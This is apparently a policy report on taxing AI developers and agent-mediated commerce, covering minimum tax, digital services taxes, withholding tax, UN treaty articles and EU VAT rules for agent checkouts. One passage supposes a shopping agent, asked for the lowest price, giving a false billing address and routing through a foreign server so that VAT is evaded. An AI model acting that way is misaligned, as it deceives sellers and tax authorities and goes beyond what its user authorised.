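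The change in income tax on the wages would be far greater. If the staff paid 20% income tax, their country would lose 3.6 million a year unless the staff found other jobs. The minimum tax would replace almost none of that revenue.

The rules treat hardware better than software because hardware is a tangible asset. If the unit bought servers for 40 million and its profit stayed the same, the deduction would rise by 2 million and the top-up tax would fall by 200,000. A model is an intangible asset, so it gives no deduction, however much it cost to train.

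The minimum tax makes shifting income through model fees less profitable but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example, a group saved 2 million by moving 10 million of profit from Country M to Country D. If the group were large enough for the minimum tax to apply and Country D's rate were topped up to 15%, the saving would fall to about 1 million.

An overall group loss doesn't prevent a top-up, because the top-up is calculated separately for each country. A developer could lose 2 billion worldwide and still owe the 9.75 million on its profitable unit in the low-tax country.

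### What changed for American groups in 2026

The country where the unit earns its profit has the first claim to the top-up, if it has a domestic top-up tax that meets the OECD's standards. Otherwise the parent's country can normally collect it. If the parent's country doesn't, other countries where the group has staff and assets can divide the tax between them.

The United States has its own minimum taxes and didn't adopt the OECD's. Its government objected to other countses topping up the tax of American groups. In January 2026 the 147 countries in the Inclusive Framework, the OECD's forum for these talks, agreed on a compromise called the side-by-side package. The OECD said the package included new safe harbours, or exemptions, for groups whose ultimate parent is in a country with sufficient minimum taxes of its own.

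The announcement didn't name the United States, but the exemption is widely known as a "US carve-out", the phrase that Baker (2026) uses in *KPMG's Tim Sarson on the UK Budget, pillar two, and taxing billionaires*. Under it, neither the country of an intermediate parent nor any of the group's other host countries can collect the top-up through the OECD's backup rules. Domestic top-up taxes still apply. For the unit in the example, the results are:

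| Parent's country | Does the low-tax country have its own top-up tax? | Who collects the 9.75 million |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Yes | The low-tax country |
| A country that applies the OECD's minimum tax | No | The parent's country |
| United States, under the original rules | No | Other countries where the group has staff and assets |
| United States, under the 2026 package | No | Nobody, under the global minimum tax |

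The United States may still tax the unit's profit. But its main minimum tax on foreign income combines a group's profits from all foreign countries, so high tax in Germany can offset low tax elsewhere. The OECD's rules don't allow this, because the group's tax rate has to reach 15% in each country.

This matters for AI because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have American parents. Before the package, a low-tax country had a strong reason to introduce its own top-up tax, because another country would otherwise collect the money. That reason no longer applies to American groups. Country D could now attract an American developer by charging 5% and having no top-up tax, but it would then give up revenue from other large groups, which would pay the top-up to another country instead. Many low-tax countries will probably keep the top-up taxes they already have, but countries without one have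 less reason to introduce one.

The package also includes a safe harbour for tax incentives based on substance, such as spending on staff or physical assets. This may make it easier for countries to attract data centres with tax breaks. The Inclusive Framework has agreed to review the evidence on how the arrangement works to watch for unfair advantages.

### Why Company R is too small

Neither pillar applies to Company R, because its annual revenue of 40 million is too low. The threshold is 500 times that revenue for Amount A and almost 19 times that revenue for the minimum tax. Both thresholds apply to the revenue of the whole group, so a group couldn't avoid them by splitting its business among several companies. But any number of independent sellers could each stay below them.

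If Amount A did apply, Company R's normal profit would be 4 million and its excess profit 16 million. A quarter of the excess, 4 million, would go to Country M, where all the customers are. Country M would collect 1 million in tax, more than the 300,000 from a routine return but less than the 2.5 million from the half-and-half formula.

The minimum tax would raise no revenue for Country M. Company R pays 10% in Country R, so the top-up would be 5% of 19.8 million (its profit less 5% of its payroll), or 990,000. Country R could collect this through a domestic top-up tax. Country M could claim a share only under the backup rule, which is for countries where the company has staff and assets, and Company R has neither in Country M.

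### Why Amount A hasn't taken effect

The treaty that would create Amount A can take effect only if at least 30 countries ratify it, including the home countries of at least 60% of the parent companies that the OECD expects it to cover. Nearly half of the companies it is expected to cover are American, so the treaty can't take effect without the United States.

Even if it could, Country M would need the countries that give up tax to join Amount A. Suppose the United States had to provide 80% of the tax relief for the invented developer and had a tax treaty with Country M, but stayed out of Amount A. Country M could then tax only 20% of its 30 million share, or 6 million. The Amount A treaty includes this limit to avoid double taxation, but as a result, the countries with the most to lose can refuse to join and greatly reduce what market countries gain.

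Countries that joined the treaty would also have to give up digital services taxes, which many see as the fallback if Pillar One fails. They could keep tests based on significant economic presence, such as India's, but not for groups covered by Amount A. Joining could be a poor exchange for a country whose largest AI suppliers make losses. The revenue threshold would fall to €10 billion seven years after the treaty took effect, unless members decided that the treaty wasn't working well.

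The talks stalled after the text came out. In April 2026 an OECD official said countries were showing more interest in continuing them (Bloomberg Law's *Countries More Interested in Digital Tax Talks, OECD Official Says* (2026)). The OECD's report to the G20 finance ministers described plans to review the earlier work and ask what countries wanted now. It gave no timetable, and the chair's statement after the ministers' April meeting didn't mention international tax, according to EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026).

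In May the finance ministers of the G7, a smaller group of rich countries that includes the United States, asked the OECD for a report by the end of 2026. Their cautious request was for a shared understanding of "any challenges" that the digital economy creates for existing tax rules, so that countries could assess how to respond. They also welcomed the side-by-side package, but the tax passages of their statement that RegFollower (2026) quotes don't mention AI.

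In October the countries in the Inclusive Framework instructed the OECD to plan how to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*). The instruction shows that they want to keep talking, but they are still far from establishing a new right to tax.

AI is a small part of these official discussions. The OECD's April report mentioned it as a risk to tax transparency, alongside crypto-assets, and the senior American delegate wanted to keep it out of the digital tax talks because it is hard to define. But Amount A already covers model fees and agent services without defining AI, because its rules depend on what a group sells and where customers use it. Governments could make Amount A more useful for AI, still without defining AI, by changing its treatment of losses and of sales through companies like Company R.

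### The United Nations as an alternative

Many developing countries prefer to negotiate at the United Nations, where they have more influence than at the OECD. Alongside the UN convention on tax cooperation, governments are drafting a protocol on tax disputes and another on cross-border services, including digital ones. The services protocol is more relevant to Company R because it could give Country M a right to tax a seller of any size that has no office there.

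The sixth negotiating session began in Nairobi on 30 November 2026 and was due to end on 10 December. Three more sessions are planned before the texts go to the UN General Assembly in September 2027. Only eight countries voted against the terms of reference, but they included the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada. Bajpai reports that the United States has said it will reject the results.

A central question for Country M is whether the convention would change existing tax treaties. Some governments support an obligation to renegotiate them to match the convention (Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). This could remove the obstacle that stops national tests for economic presence from working against companies from treaty countries. But Ireland, speaking for all 27 EU members at the end of the first week in Nairobi, wanted the protocols to be optional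 and any duty to modify existing commitments to apply only to countries that explicitly accept it (*UN tax convention*, 2025, a page of live updates from the campaign group Tax Justice Network).

The Nairobi talks also covered low-tax countries. India proposed to define harmful tax practices as those that distort cross-border taxation or erode another country's tax base. Country D's 5% rate could well meet that definition if developers moved profit there through model fees. But the draft wouldn't require countries to end such practices or avoid new ones. Several African countries wanted a stronger duty to act, while Mexico, Switzerland, Spain and others opposed it.

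Tax Justice Network's summaries of these discussions don't mention AI, but campaigners outside the negotiations do. In *Taxing Tech in Age of AI Could Fund Human Rights*, Saadoun (2026), an adviser at Human Rights Watch, sees the UN convention as a chance to tax multinational technology companies properly, at a time when AI may reduce tax revenue from wages and increase the need for public support. Saadoun adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have floated proposals that would raise taxes on companies that benefit from AI.

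The convention could be better for Country M than Amount A because it might cover small companies and sales by loss-making ones. But if the EU's position prevails, Country M will gain a right to tax Company R only if Country R agrees, and Country R could still lose 2 million a year by doing so.

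## Taxing gross payments where income tax does not reach

Country M could also tax its customers' payments to Company R instead of Company R's profit. Governments have two main tools for this. A digital services tax (DST) applies to a large company's revenue from certain digital services in a country. A withholding tax is one that the customer deducts from a payment to a foreign seller and sends to the government. Both usually apply to gross amounts, so the seller's costs don't reduce the tax.

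### How the two taxes work

| | DST | Withholding tax |
|---|---|---|
| Who sends the money | The seller's group, usually once a year | The customer, out of each payment |
| Tax base | Revenue from listed digital services | Listed kinds of payment to foreign sellers |
| Link with the country | The users are there | The payer is usually there |
| Effect of tax treaties | Designed to fall outside them | Treaties often forbid or cap it |

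A digital services tax (DST) and a withholding tax can let different countries tax the same sale. Suppose a hotel in Kenya buys advertising from an American platform, and the people who see it are in France. France can charge a DST because the viewers are there, but it couldn't use a withholding tax because nobody in France pays for the advertising. Kenya could withhold tax from the payment because the hotel is there.

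Companies locate users for a DST from evidence such as delivery addresses and IP addresses, the numbers that identify a device's internet connection. Hebous and colleagues found that taxes on cloud computing or streaming often rely only on the paying customer's location, even if that customer is a business that sells to people elsewhere.

Company R's users and customers are in Country M, so either tax would give Country M a claim. Like Amount A, neither tax would apply to the 12 million that Company R pays for its model.

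### What a DST would cost Company R

A 3% DST on sales of 40 million would take 1.2 million, or 6% of Company R's profit of 20 million. That is more than Country M would collect from a routine return (300,000) or Amount A (1 million), and Country M could impose the tax without changing its treaty. Country R would probably let Company R deduct the DST as an expense, but that would save the company only 120,000.

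If the developer raises its fee from 12 million to 30 million, Company R's profit falls to 2 million. The DST is still 1.2 million, which is 60% of that profit. A DST takes a share of profit equal to its rate divided by the profit margin. A company with a margin below 3% would owe more than its whole profit, and one that made a loss would still owe the tax.

Britain softens this with an alternative calculation for services with low margins. According to HM Treasury's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), it helps when the operating margin is below 2.5%. Company R wouldn't benefit, because its margin would be 5% even in the bad year.

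Most DSTs would exempt Company R. Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Türkiye tax only groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million, the same threshold as the global minimum tax. Nepal, however, charges foreign sellers 2% on all digital services once their sales there pass about €12,000, so a company with Company R's sales in Nepal would probably owe 800,000.

DSTs avoid one of the main weaknesses of Amount A, which raised nothing from the invented AI developer in the year it made a loss. A 3% DST on all of the developer's €1.2 billion of sales in Country M would raise €36 million every year, compared with €7.5 million under Amount A in the developer's best year. But most DSTs don't cover what AI developers mainly sell.

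### Which AI services do existing DSTs cover?

Britain and Austria wrote their DSTs before chatbots were common, and the two laws would treat AI services differently.

| Revenue | Britain (2%) | Austria (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | Probably not covered, unless the chatbot is a search engine | Not covered |
| Paid access to a model | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered |
| Advertising in a chatbot | Uncertain | Probably covered |
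| Commission on an agent's purchase | Uncertain | Not covered, unless the shop is really paying for advertising |

Britain's *Finance Act 2020* (2020) taxes revenue from social media services, internet search engines and online marketplaces. A company that sells businesses access to its model provides none of these. Company R wouldn't be covered either, whatever its size, because it sells its own service and doesn't run a marketplace for other sellers.

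An AI service that people use mainly to search the web is probably a search engine under the Act, but a general assistant probably isn't. The Act doesn't define the term, but *DST16200*, a page of HMRC's tax manual, describes a service whose core purpose is to let users search for webpages or information across the internet. Results usually appear as a list of links "or other information" ordered by relevance. A chatbot that looks up the news and summarises it comes close to this description. But people also use general assistants to write letters and fix code, and many answers come from the model without any search.

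If a chatbot counted as a search engine, its subscriptions would be taxable as well as its advertising, because the Act covers all revenue that arises in connection with a search engine and its British users. If a subscription also paid for other services, the developer would have to work out a "just and reasonable" share of the revenue to attribute to the search engine.

Some assistants buy their search results from another company. Under HMRC's *DST16600*, the company that performs the search normally counts as the provider of the search engine, not the website that displays the results, because HMRC regards the website as passive. A chatbot is less passive, since it decides what to search for and writes an answer from the results.

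The same problem arises with advertising in Britain, where the tax covers only advertisements that appear on one of the three listed services or benefit significantly from their association with one. An advertisement in a chatbot could escape the tax even though the same advertisement beside search results would be taxed.

Austria's digital tax covers only advertising, but it applies to any digital interface. The Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Digital Tax Act 2020* lists banners, search engine advertising and "comparable advertising services". A labelled advertisement under a chatbot's answer seems to qualify. A paid recommendation inside the answer is less certain to qualify, but the law lets the government specify further types of advertising as technology develops, according to WTS's *Digital (online) advertising tax* (2020).

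An advertisement is harder to locate when only an agent sees it. Austria's tax applies if the advertisement reaches a user's device with an Austrian IP address, but Meta's Muse browses from a virtual machine in the cloud. If a shopper in Vienna used a similar agent running on a machine in Ohio, the advertisement might never reach an Austrian device. The British test has a similar gap because it depends on whether British users view or "otherwise consume" the advertising.

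Whether Britain's digital services tax covers an assistant's commissions depends on its definition of a marketplace. Under HMRC's *DST18100*, the service must enable users to sell things to other users, and this must be one of its main purposes. Shops that list their products inside an assistant and pay a fee for each sale look like users who sell through it, but a shop is hardly using the assistant when the agent fills in the order form on the shop's own website. It may also be hard to show that shopping is a main purpose of a general assistant, although it was the most common use of Muse in its first weeks.

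If an assistant did count as a marketplace, all the commission on a purchase by someone in Britain would normally be British revenue, even if the shop was abroad. The tax on a $10 commission would be 20 cents. Meta would owe this straight away if it launched Muse in Britain, because Meta's social media business already exceeds the thresholds. A new company would owe nothing until it had £500 million of worldwide revenue from the listed services, including £25 million from British users.

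A company's tax would therefore depend on how it charges. Austria would collect 5% of the fees if the operator of a large assistant charged shops for a prominent place in its answers, but nothing if it charged them only when a sale went through.

### Withholding tax on Company R's sales

A 10% withholding tax on payments by businesses in Country M would take 3 million of the 30 million they pay Company R. But the treaty with Country R doesn't allow this tax, because Company R has no permanent establishment (PE) in Country M.

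Suppose the two countries changed the treaty. If costs are proportional to sales, Company R's profit on its business customers is 15 million, on which Country R charges 1.5 million. Country R would normally credit the foreign tax, but only up to that 1.5 million. Company R would then pay 3 million in withholding tax to Country M and 500,000 to Country R, or 3.5 million in all. If its total profit were only 2 million, the withholding tax would exceed it.

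The customers may end up paying the tax instead, because contracts often contain a gross-up clause that requires the customer to cover any withholding tax. Company R's customers would then have to pay 33.3 million to leave it with 30 million after a 10% tax.

Consumers can't realistically withhold. If each of Company R's consumers spent 200 a year, 50,000 people would have to withhold 20 each and send it to the tax authority. Most would never have heard of the rule, and an online checkout normally takes the full price or refuses the sale. The authority also has less power over consumers. It can deny a business a tax deduction for a payment if the business didn't withhold, but consumers don't claim deductions for their bookkeeping bills.

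Some countries make banks or card companies withhold the tax instead. Uruguay does this for films and music that its residents stream from abroad, and Paraguay does it for digital services to consumers. The bank still has to know which payments are for taxable services, and card records may not show this.

### The UN's treaty articles

The United Nations publishes a model tax treaty that gives more rights to the countries where customers are than the OECD's model does. Since 2017 it has added several ways to tax services without a PE:

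| Provision | What it covers | Would it cover Company R's sales? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12A (2017) | Managerial, technical and consultancy services to businesses | Perhaps, but routine bookkeeping may not qualify |
| Article 12B (2021) | Automated digital services, including those for consumers | Probably, since people do little of the work |
| Article 12AA (agreed in 2025) | Services in general, replacing 12A | Yes |
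| Wider definition of royalties (agreed in 2025) | Payments to use software, even without rights to copy or adapt it | Probably not, because customers pay for finished accounts |

Under Article 12B, each pair of countries negotiates a maximum rate, and the UN's Commentary suggests 3% or 4% of gross payments. At 4%, Country M could collect 1.2 million from Company R's business customers, and another 400,000 if card companies collected the tax on sales to consumers.

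Article 12B also lets the seller choose to pay tax on profit instead. The customer's country applies its ordinary rate to 30% of the seller's profit on sales there. Company R's profit on these sales is 20 million, so it would owe 25% of 6 million, or 1.5 million, slightly less than the 1.6 million it would owe on gross payments. If its profit were only 2 million, it would owe 150,000. This option removes much of the unfairness of a gross tax, but Country M would have to check Company R's accounts to apply it.

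Article 12AA applies regardless of how automated a service is. This is useful for taxing services provided by AI agents, since a company could otherwise argue that its staff's supervision took the service outside Article 12B. But the article also covers ordinary consulting and other services with low margins, where a tax on gross payments can easily exceed the profit. Some members of the UN committee objected that it moves too much tax from the country where people do the work to the customer's country.

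Most countries treat a payment for ordinary software as business profit, because the buyer is paying to use a copy, not to exploit the copyright. The new definition of royalties reverses this common interpretation of treaties, so the payment can be a royalty, which the customer's country may tax. If Company R licensed its agent to customers who ran it themselves, Country M could probably tax the fees. The treatment of payments for access to a model over the internet is less clear, since they may still count as payments for a service.

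All four provisions depend mainly on who pays, so they could let Country R tax the 12 million that Company R pays its developer. At a rate of 4%, Country R would collect 480,000.

These articles have no effect until countries put them into their own treaties. Hebous and colleagues found provisions like Article 12A in treaties in force, but none like 12B or 12AA. In a forecast for the International Chamber of Commerce, a business group, Oxford Economics found that 12AA could reduce trade, investment and growth enough to cancel out the revenue it raised. Tax Justice Network replied that the forecast overstated these costs and undervalued the protection against profit shifting. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and there are no results yet to test their claims.

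Research on older withholding taxes is only partly helpful. Hebous and colleagues cite a 2025 study which found that higher rates are associated with lower imports of technical services and intellectual property. This could mean that multinational groups shift less profit, or that businesses buy fewer services they need. The trade data can't separate these two effects because they combine payments between related companies with payments to outsiders.

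### Who bears a DST

A company that pays a DST may recover it by raising its prices. Governments justify the tax as a way to reach foreign companies' profits, so it largely fails if advertisers, sellers and consumers bear the cost.

The best evidence on who bears DSTs comes from a 2025 study by Langenmayr and Muddasani, as described by Hebous and colleagues. It examined the fees that Amazon charges other sellers for storing and delivering their goods in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. Amazon raised these fees because of DSTs, and the researchers compared the increases with the prices of individual products. Sellers bore a substantial part of the cost and passed much of it on to consumers. The result is relevant to agents that charge shops commission because the tax fell on Amazon's service as a marketplace, even though the goods were physical.

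Google adds a separate charge to advertisers' bills in countries with a DST:

| Country | DST rate | Google's surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% |
| France | 3% | 2% |
| Britain | 2% | 2% |

Google could still bear most of the tax, even though the surcharge appears to pass nearly all of it on to advertisers, because Google sells much of its advertising by auction. An Austrian advertiser willing to spend €100 can bid about €95, and the surcharge then brings the total back to €100.

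A widely quoted forecast for France is much less convincing. Deloitte estimated in 2019 that consumers would bear about 55% of the French DST, businesses that use the platforms 40%, and the large internet companies only 5%. Deloitte made this estimate before anyone could observe the tax's effects, in a study for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

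Hebous and colleagues also compared imports of digital services with imports of other services before and after countries adopted a DST, using countries without one as a control group. Their data cover 2005 to 2023. Imports of digital services fell relative to other services by a statistically significant amount, as one would expect if DSTs made them more expensive. Hebous and colleagues call this evidence suggestive. Another reason for caution is that their category of digital services consists of telecommunications, computer and information services. Trade statistics normally record advertising elsewhere, so much of what they measured was not what DSTs tax.

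AI companies may pass on more of a digital services tax (DST) than older platforms. If serving another user costs a platform almost nothing, the price that brings in the most revenue before a DST also brings in the most after it, so the platform has no reason to raise its price. An AI developer, however, pays for computing every time its model answers. After a 3% DST, it keeps 97 cents of each euro, which gives it the same reason to raise prices as a 3.1% increase in the cost of computing. Competition could change this, but the argument that DSTs fall on pure profit is weaker for AI.

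The legal burden of Britain's digital services tax (DST) fell on 18 groups in its first year, and five of them paid about 90% of the tax. Receipts rose from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25, and the government's fiscal watchdog expected £1.4 billion in 2030–31, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025). In most countries that have a DST, it raises less than 0.1% of tax revenue.

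### Tariff threats and withdrawals

France introduced the first of the main European DSTs in 2019. Austria, Italy, Britain and Türkiye followed in 2020 and Spain in 2021. The United States prepared tariffs on French cosmetics and handbags, and later on goods from other countries with DSTs. It dropped them in 2021 when governments agreed to replace DSTs with Pillar One.

Pillar One stalled and most of the taxes stayed, but India and Canada withdrew theirs under American pressure. India ended its 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024 and an older tax on online advertising in April 2025, as it tried to avoid American tariffs. Canada passed a 3% DST in June 2024. President Trump broke off trade talks over it in June 2025, and Canada withdrew the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due.

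The United States then began addressing DSTs in trade agreements. By May 2026 it had finalised agreements with nine partners, including Indonesia, Malaysia, Argentina and Taiwan. All nine promised not to impose DSTs that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". The words "in fact" matter because most DSTs don't mention nationality.

Trump also threatened countries that kept their taxes. In April 2026 he warned Britain of a "big tariff", according to *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. In June he threatened a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne, and then on all goods from any country that taxed American technology companies in this way, according to 鉅亨網's *#數位稅 新聞*, a Taiwanese news page on digital taxes. The European Commission answered that it would respond quickly to any unjustified measure.

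The threats have not stopped every government. Tax Notes International reported in May 2026 that Poland would go ahead with its planned DST despite the American reaction. Türkiye is keeping its tax but will halve the rate to 2.5% in January 2027.

### Do DSTs discriminate?

The American case against these taxes is mainly about who pays them. CCIA (2025) complained that Britain had collected $1 billion, largely from American companies. High thresholds exempt most smaller local competitors, and the taxes cover search and social media, where American companies dominate. *An updated look at the UK DST* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, adds that reforms since 2020 have changed how much tax these companies pay, and that Britain should have asked whether its original reasons for the tax still hold.

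Governments reply that the same rules apply to every large company. HM Treasury holds that businesses should pay tax on the value they derive from their British activities, wherever they are headquartered. High thresholds also have a practical purpose, because tracking users' locations is expensive for a small company.

The charge of discrimination is strongest against taxes like Nepal's and India's former levy, which applied only to foreign sellers. It is weaker against European DSTs, which a large European marketplace also has to pay. But a tax with neutral rules can still fall mostly on one country's companies, and governments knew which companies would pay when they chose the services and thresholds. That probably wouldn't make European DSTs discriminatory in law, but they might count as discriminatory "in fact" under the American agreements.

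The evidence on prices weakens both sides' arguments. If Google and Amazon pass the tax on to European advertisers and sellers, the United States can't claim that its companies bear the whole cost, and European governments can't claim to be taxing only those companies' profits.

### The EU's proposed levy

On 21 November 2026 António Costa, president of the European Council, proposed a 3% levy to help pay for the EU's 2028–2034 budget. It would apply to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and at least €50 million in digital revenue in the EU, according to Gulf News' *EU targets Big Tech with new tax to fund budget* (2026). The levy would cover online advertising, digital intermediation and user data.

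The Commission expects the levy to raise about €5.9 billion a year, according to an internal document cited in *Tech lobby CCIA urges EU leaders to reject a 3% digital services* (Stanciuc, 2026). The levy would come on top of the national DSTs in France, Italy and Spain, so a company could pay 6% on the same French advertising revenue. CCIA's European branch says the levy would fall hardest on American companies but would also catch many European retailers and media groups. The levy therefore looks broader than its critics suggest, though CCIA's account doesn't show who would pay most of it.

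After EU leaders met on 26 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said the tax had "broad support" (The Brussels Times' *EU budget talks eye digital tax amid Ukraine aid and tough cuts* (2026)). France backs it, but Euronews' *EU budget talks* (2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, had vowed to oppose a "self-defeating" tax. Sweden and other countries that want a smaller budget have also been sceptical of new taxes. Since EU tax laws need unanimous agreement, Ireland alone could block the tax.

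The levy was still a proposal as of 4 December. Leaders hoped to agree on the whole budget by the end of the year, and the detailed law would return to the member states' agenda in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *EU Budget Talks Revive Proposed 3% Digital Levy for 2028-2034* (2026).

That law will determine how much the levy matters for AI. The Commission's 2018 proposal, which Costa's plan revives, defined intermediation as a service through which users find each other and trade directly (Hoeltschl, Inzinger and colleagues, 2020). If the EU keeps that definition, the levy could cover advertising in chatbots and some commissions on agents' purchases, but not subscriptions or paid access to models, from which an AI developer could earn billions of euros in Europe without owing the levy.

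## Charging VAT and sales tax on purchases made through agents

Most digital services taxes don't cover AI subscriptions, but VAT does. VAT also covers what agents buy and sell, whether or not the seller makes a profit or has an office in the country. Country M can therefore collect VAT on Company R's sales even though it can't tax the company's profit.

For each purchase, the tax authority has to decide who supplied what to whom, which country taxes that supply, who must collect the tax, and what evidence shows where the customer is. An agent rarely changes the first two answers, but it can change the last two.

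### One purchase, several supplies

Suppose a shopper in Vienna asks an AI assistant to find her some headphones. She buys a pair for €100 before VAT from a shop in Canada, which posts them to her. She also pays the company that provides the assistant €20 a month, and the shop pays that company a €5 commission. Austria's VAT rate is 20%.

| Supply | Seller and buyer | Country that taxes it | Who accounts for the VAT |
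|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones, €100 | Shop to shopper | Austria, where they arrive | The shop or the provider, depending on the checkout |
| Subscription, €20 a month | Provider to shopper | Austria, where she lives | The provider, which owes €4 |
| Commission, €5 | Provider to shop | Canada, where the shop is | Usually the shop, under Canadian rules |

The subscription is an electronically supplied service. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) No 282/2011* defines this as a service that is delivered over a network, is essentially automated and involves minimal human intervention. Briselius, in *AI agents as Intermediaries*, a 2026 master's thesis from Lund University, concludes that shopping assistants qualify because staff train the model and watch for breakdowns but don't work on individual answers.

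This classification matters because EU law taxes electronic services to consumers where the consumer lives, but many other services where the seller is. The regulation does not treat professional advice sent to clients by email as an electronic service. A foreign firm whose clerks did bookkeeping by email could therefore owe no VAT on sales to EU consumers, while Company R's automated service would be taxable. Country M avoids this difference by taxing both in the customer's country.

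Many assistants are free, so their use usually carries no VAT. According to Briselius, the EU's VAT Committee has considered whether providing data in return for a free service is a taxable exchange. It thinks not if everyone gets the same service whatever data they provide, but there could be a taxable exchange if users who withhold data get a worse service. The Italian tax authorities have argued that even ordinary free access is barter. If the committee is right, a free assistant funded by advertising brings in little VAT, because most advertisers can deduct the VAT on their advertisements.

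### Evidence of where the customer is

For physical goods, the delivery address normally shows where the buyer is, since a shopper who gives a false one won't receive the goods. Buyers of digital services are harder to locate. Under the regulation, a seller generally needs two pieces of evidence that agree, such as the customer's billing address, bank details or IP address, or the country of the phone's SIM card. EU sellers with no more than €100,000 a year of such sales need only one piece, but it must come from someone other than the seller or the customer.

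An agent running in the cloud makes some of this evidence useless. If the shopper in Vienna uses an agent that runs on a machine in Ohio, the IP address indicates the United States. Her billing address and bank still indicate Austria, so the seller has two matching pieces of evidence. But if the agent pays with a single-use virtual card that shows only the issuer's country, the seller may have only the address that the agent typed in.

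VATupdate's *Agentic Commerce and EU VAT Compliance* (2025) warns that agents make customers harder to locate and could help them evade tax. An agent could do this without being told to cheat. If asked to find the lowest price, it might discover that a subscription costs less with a billing address in a country with lower VAT, then give an address there and connect through a server in that country. The billing address and IP address would match, but both would indicate the wrong country.

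The EU rule counts pieces of evidence even if they all came from the same agent. It also protects the seller, because a tax authority can set aside the result only if there are signs of misuse or abuse by the seller. Requiring at least one piece from a third party, such as a payment provider, would make the rule much stronger. Small sellers already have to meet this requirement.

### Three kinds of checkout

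The assistant can send the shopper to the shop's website, take her order and pass it to the shop with her payment, or sell her the headphones in its provider's own name.

| Checkout | Provider's role under EU law | Who owes VAT on the headphones | Who owes American sales tax on a similar sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the shop | Intermediary or advertiser | The shop, or the shopper at the border | The shop |
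| Order and payment passed on | Intermediary, and probably a deemed supplier | Probably the provider | Often the provider |
| Sale in the provider's own name | Undisclosed agent or reseller | The provider | The provider |

An undisclosed agent arranges a sale in its own name on behalf of somebody else. EU law treats this as two sales, from the shop to the agent and from the agent to the customer (VATupdate, *VAT Concepts Explained*, 2026). A deemed supplier is a platform that the law treats the same way even though the customer knows who the real seller is.

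Either status makes the provider responsible for €20 of VAT on a sale that earns it €5. If it forgot to charge the tax, it would owe four times its commission. Under the regulation, a platform that is the deemed supplier of goods doesn't owe extra VAT if it had to rely on the shop's information and couldn't reasonably have known that the information was wrong.

For goods, the deemed-supplier rule applies in only two cases. It covers imports in consignments worth up to €150, whoever sells them, as Irish Revenue's *Deemed supplier* explains. It also covers goods of any value that a seller from outside the EU supplies to consumers within it. If an Austrian shop sold the headphones from its own stock in Vienna, the shop would owe the VAT unless the provider sold them in its own name.

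The link is the simplest case, because the regulation excludes platforms that only redirect customers. If the Canadian shop fails to charge VAT, there is still a check at the border for goods, but not for digital services. Čičin-Šain writes in *The Intermediary Collection Model in the European VAT System* that in most EU countries the customer owes the import VAT, and a courier or postal service can collect it.

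### The Lund thesis on buying inside a chat

Briselius focuses on the disputed middle case, in which the customer confirms the purchase inside the chat and the provider passes the order to the shop. The thesis covers only goods, and only purchases the customer confirms.

The first question is whether the provider is an undisclosed agent. Courts used to look mainly at whose name the customer saw, which would be the shop's. But in *Fenix International* (2023), a case about OnlyFans, the EU's Court of Justice gave more weight to the platform's powers. A platform that authorises the charge or the delivery, or sets the general terms of the sale, counts as the supplier. Grant Thornton's *ECJ clarifies VAT Treatment of online platforms in XYRALITY GmbH* reports that the court applied the same reasoning in *Xyrality* (2025) to an app store that sold a developer's games. It didn't matter that order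 confirmations named the developer, according to Baker McKenzie's *CJEU judgment in XYRALITY (C-101/24)*.

Both cases were about services, but Briselius thinks the test extends to goods because the court interprets the two rules together. The provider doesn't meet the test because the customer pays the shop, which sends the goods and sets the price and return policy. The provider influences the purchase by choosing which products the customer sees, but it doesn't control the terms of the sale. Briselius adds that the answer could differ for a company like Google, which can use its own payment service.

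The deemed-supplier rule asks a different question: do the customer and the shop come into contact through the provider's interface, and does a sale result there? In a chat checkout, they do. The provider can still escape if it meets all three of these conditions:

1. It doesn't set any of the terms of the sale.
2. It isn't involved in authorising the charge.
3. It isn't involved in ordering or delivering the goods.

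Each condition also covers indirect involvement. The provider probably meets the first. Under the Commission's explanatory notes, it fails the other two because it connects the customer to a payment processor and supplies the checkout. But the notes aren't binding, and a court could decide that the provider only displays an order that the shop then takes. Briselius finds the broader reading stronger but contested, and concludes that neither rule fully covers the provider. Briselius sees a possible gap because the provider knows as much about the sale as an ordinary marketplace does.

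This conclusion seems too cautious about the third condition. A customer who presses a "buy" button in a chat has placed her order there, so the company that supplies the button seems at least indirectly involved. The larger gap is that a provider can avoid the rule by changing its checkout.

OpenAI has since changed its checkout arrangement, though it gave a different reason. It launched Instant Checkout, one of the products that Briselius examines, in September 2025 and later ended it, saying that the product "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". According to The Keyword's *OpenAI ChatGPT Instant Checkout scrapped*, OpenAI let merchants use their own checkouts instead.

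Newer agents can also fill in the shop's own checkout. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, lets browser agents place an order once the buyer confirms it. Amazon's "Buy for Me" works similarly on other companies' websites. The shop isn't offering its goods through the agent provider's interface, so the deemed-supplier rule arguably doesn't apply. The provider can therefore have less responsibility for the tax when its agent does more of the shopper's work.

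### Digital services, flats and taxis

The EU's rules are stricter when the assistant sells digital services. A platform that takes part in such a sale is presumed to act in its own name, and it can't rebut the presumption if it authorises the charge or delivery, or sets the general terms. Čičin-Šain notes that the only explicit exclusion is for companies that just process payments.

Company R could benefit from a rule like this. If consumers in Country M bought its bookkeeping through an assistant that authorised their payments, the assistant's provider would be the supplier and would owe the VAT. Country M could then deal with one large provider instead of many small sellers.

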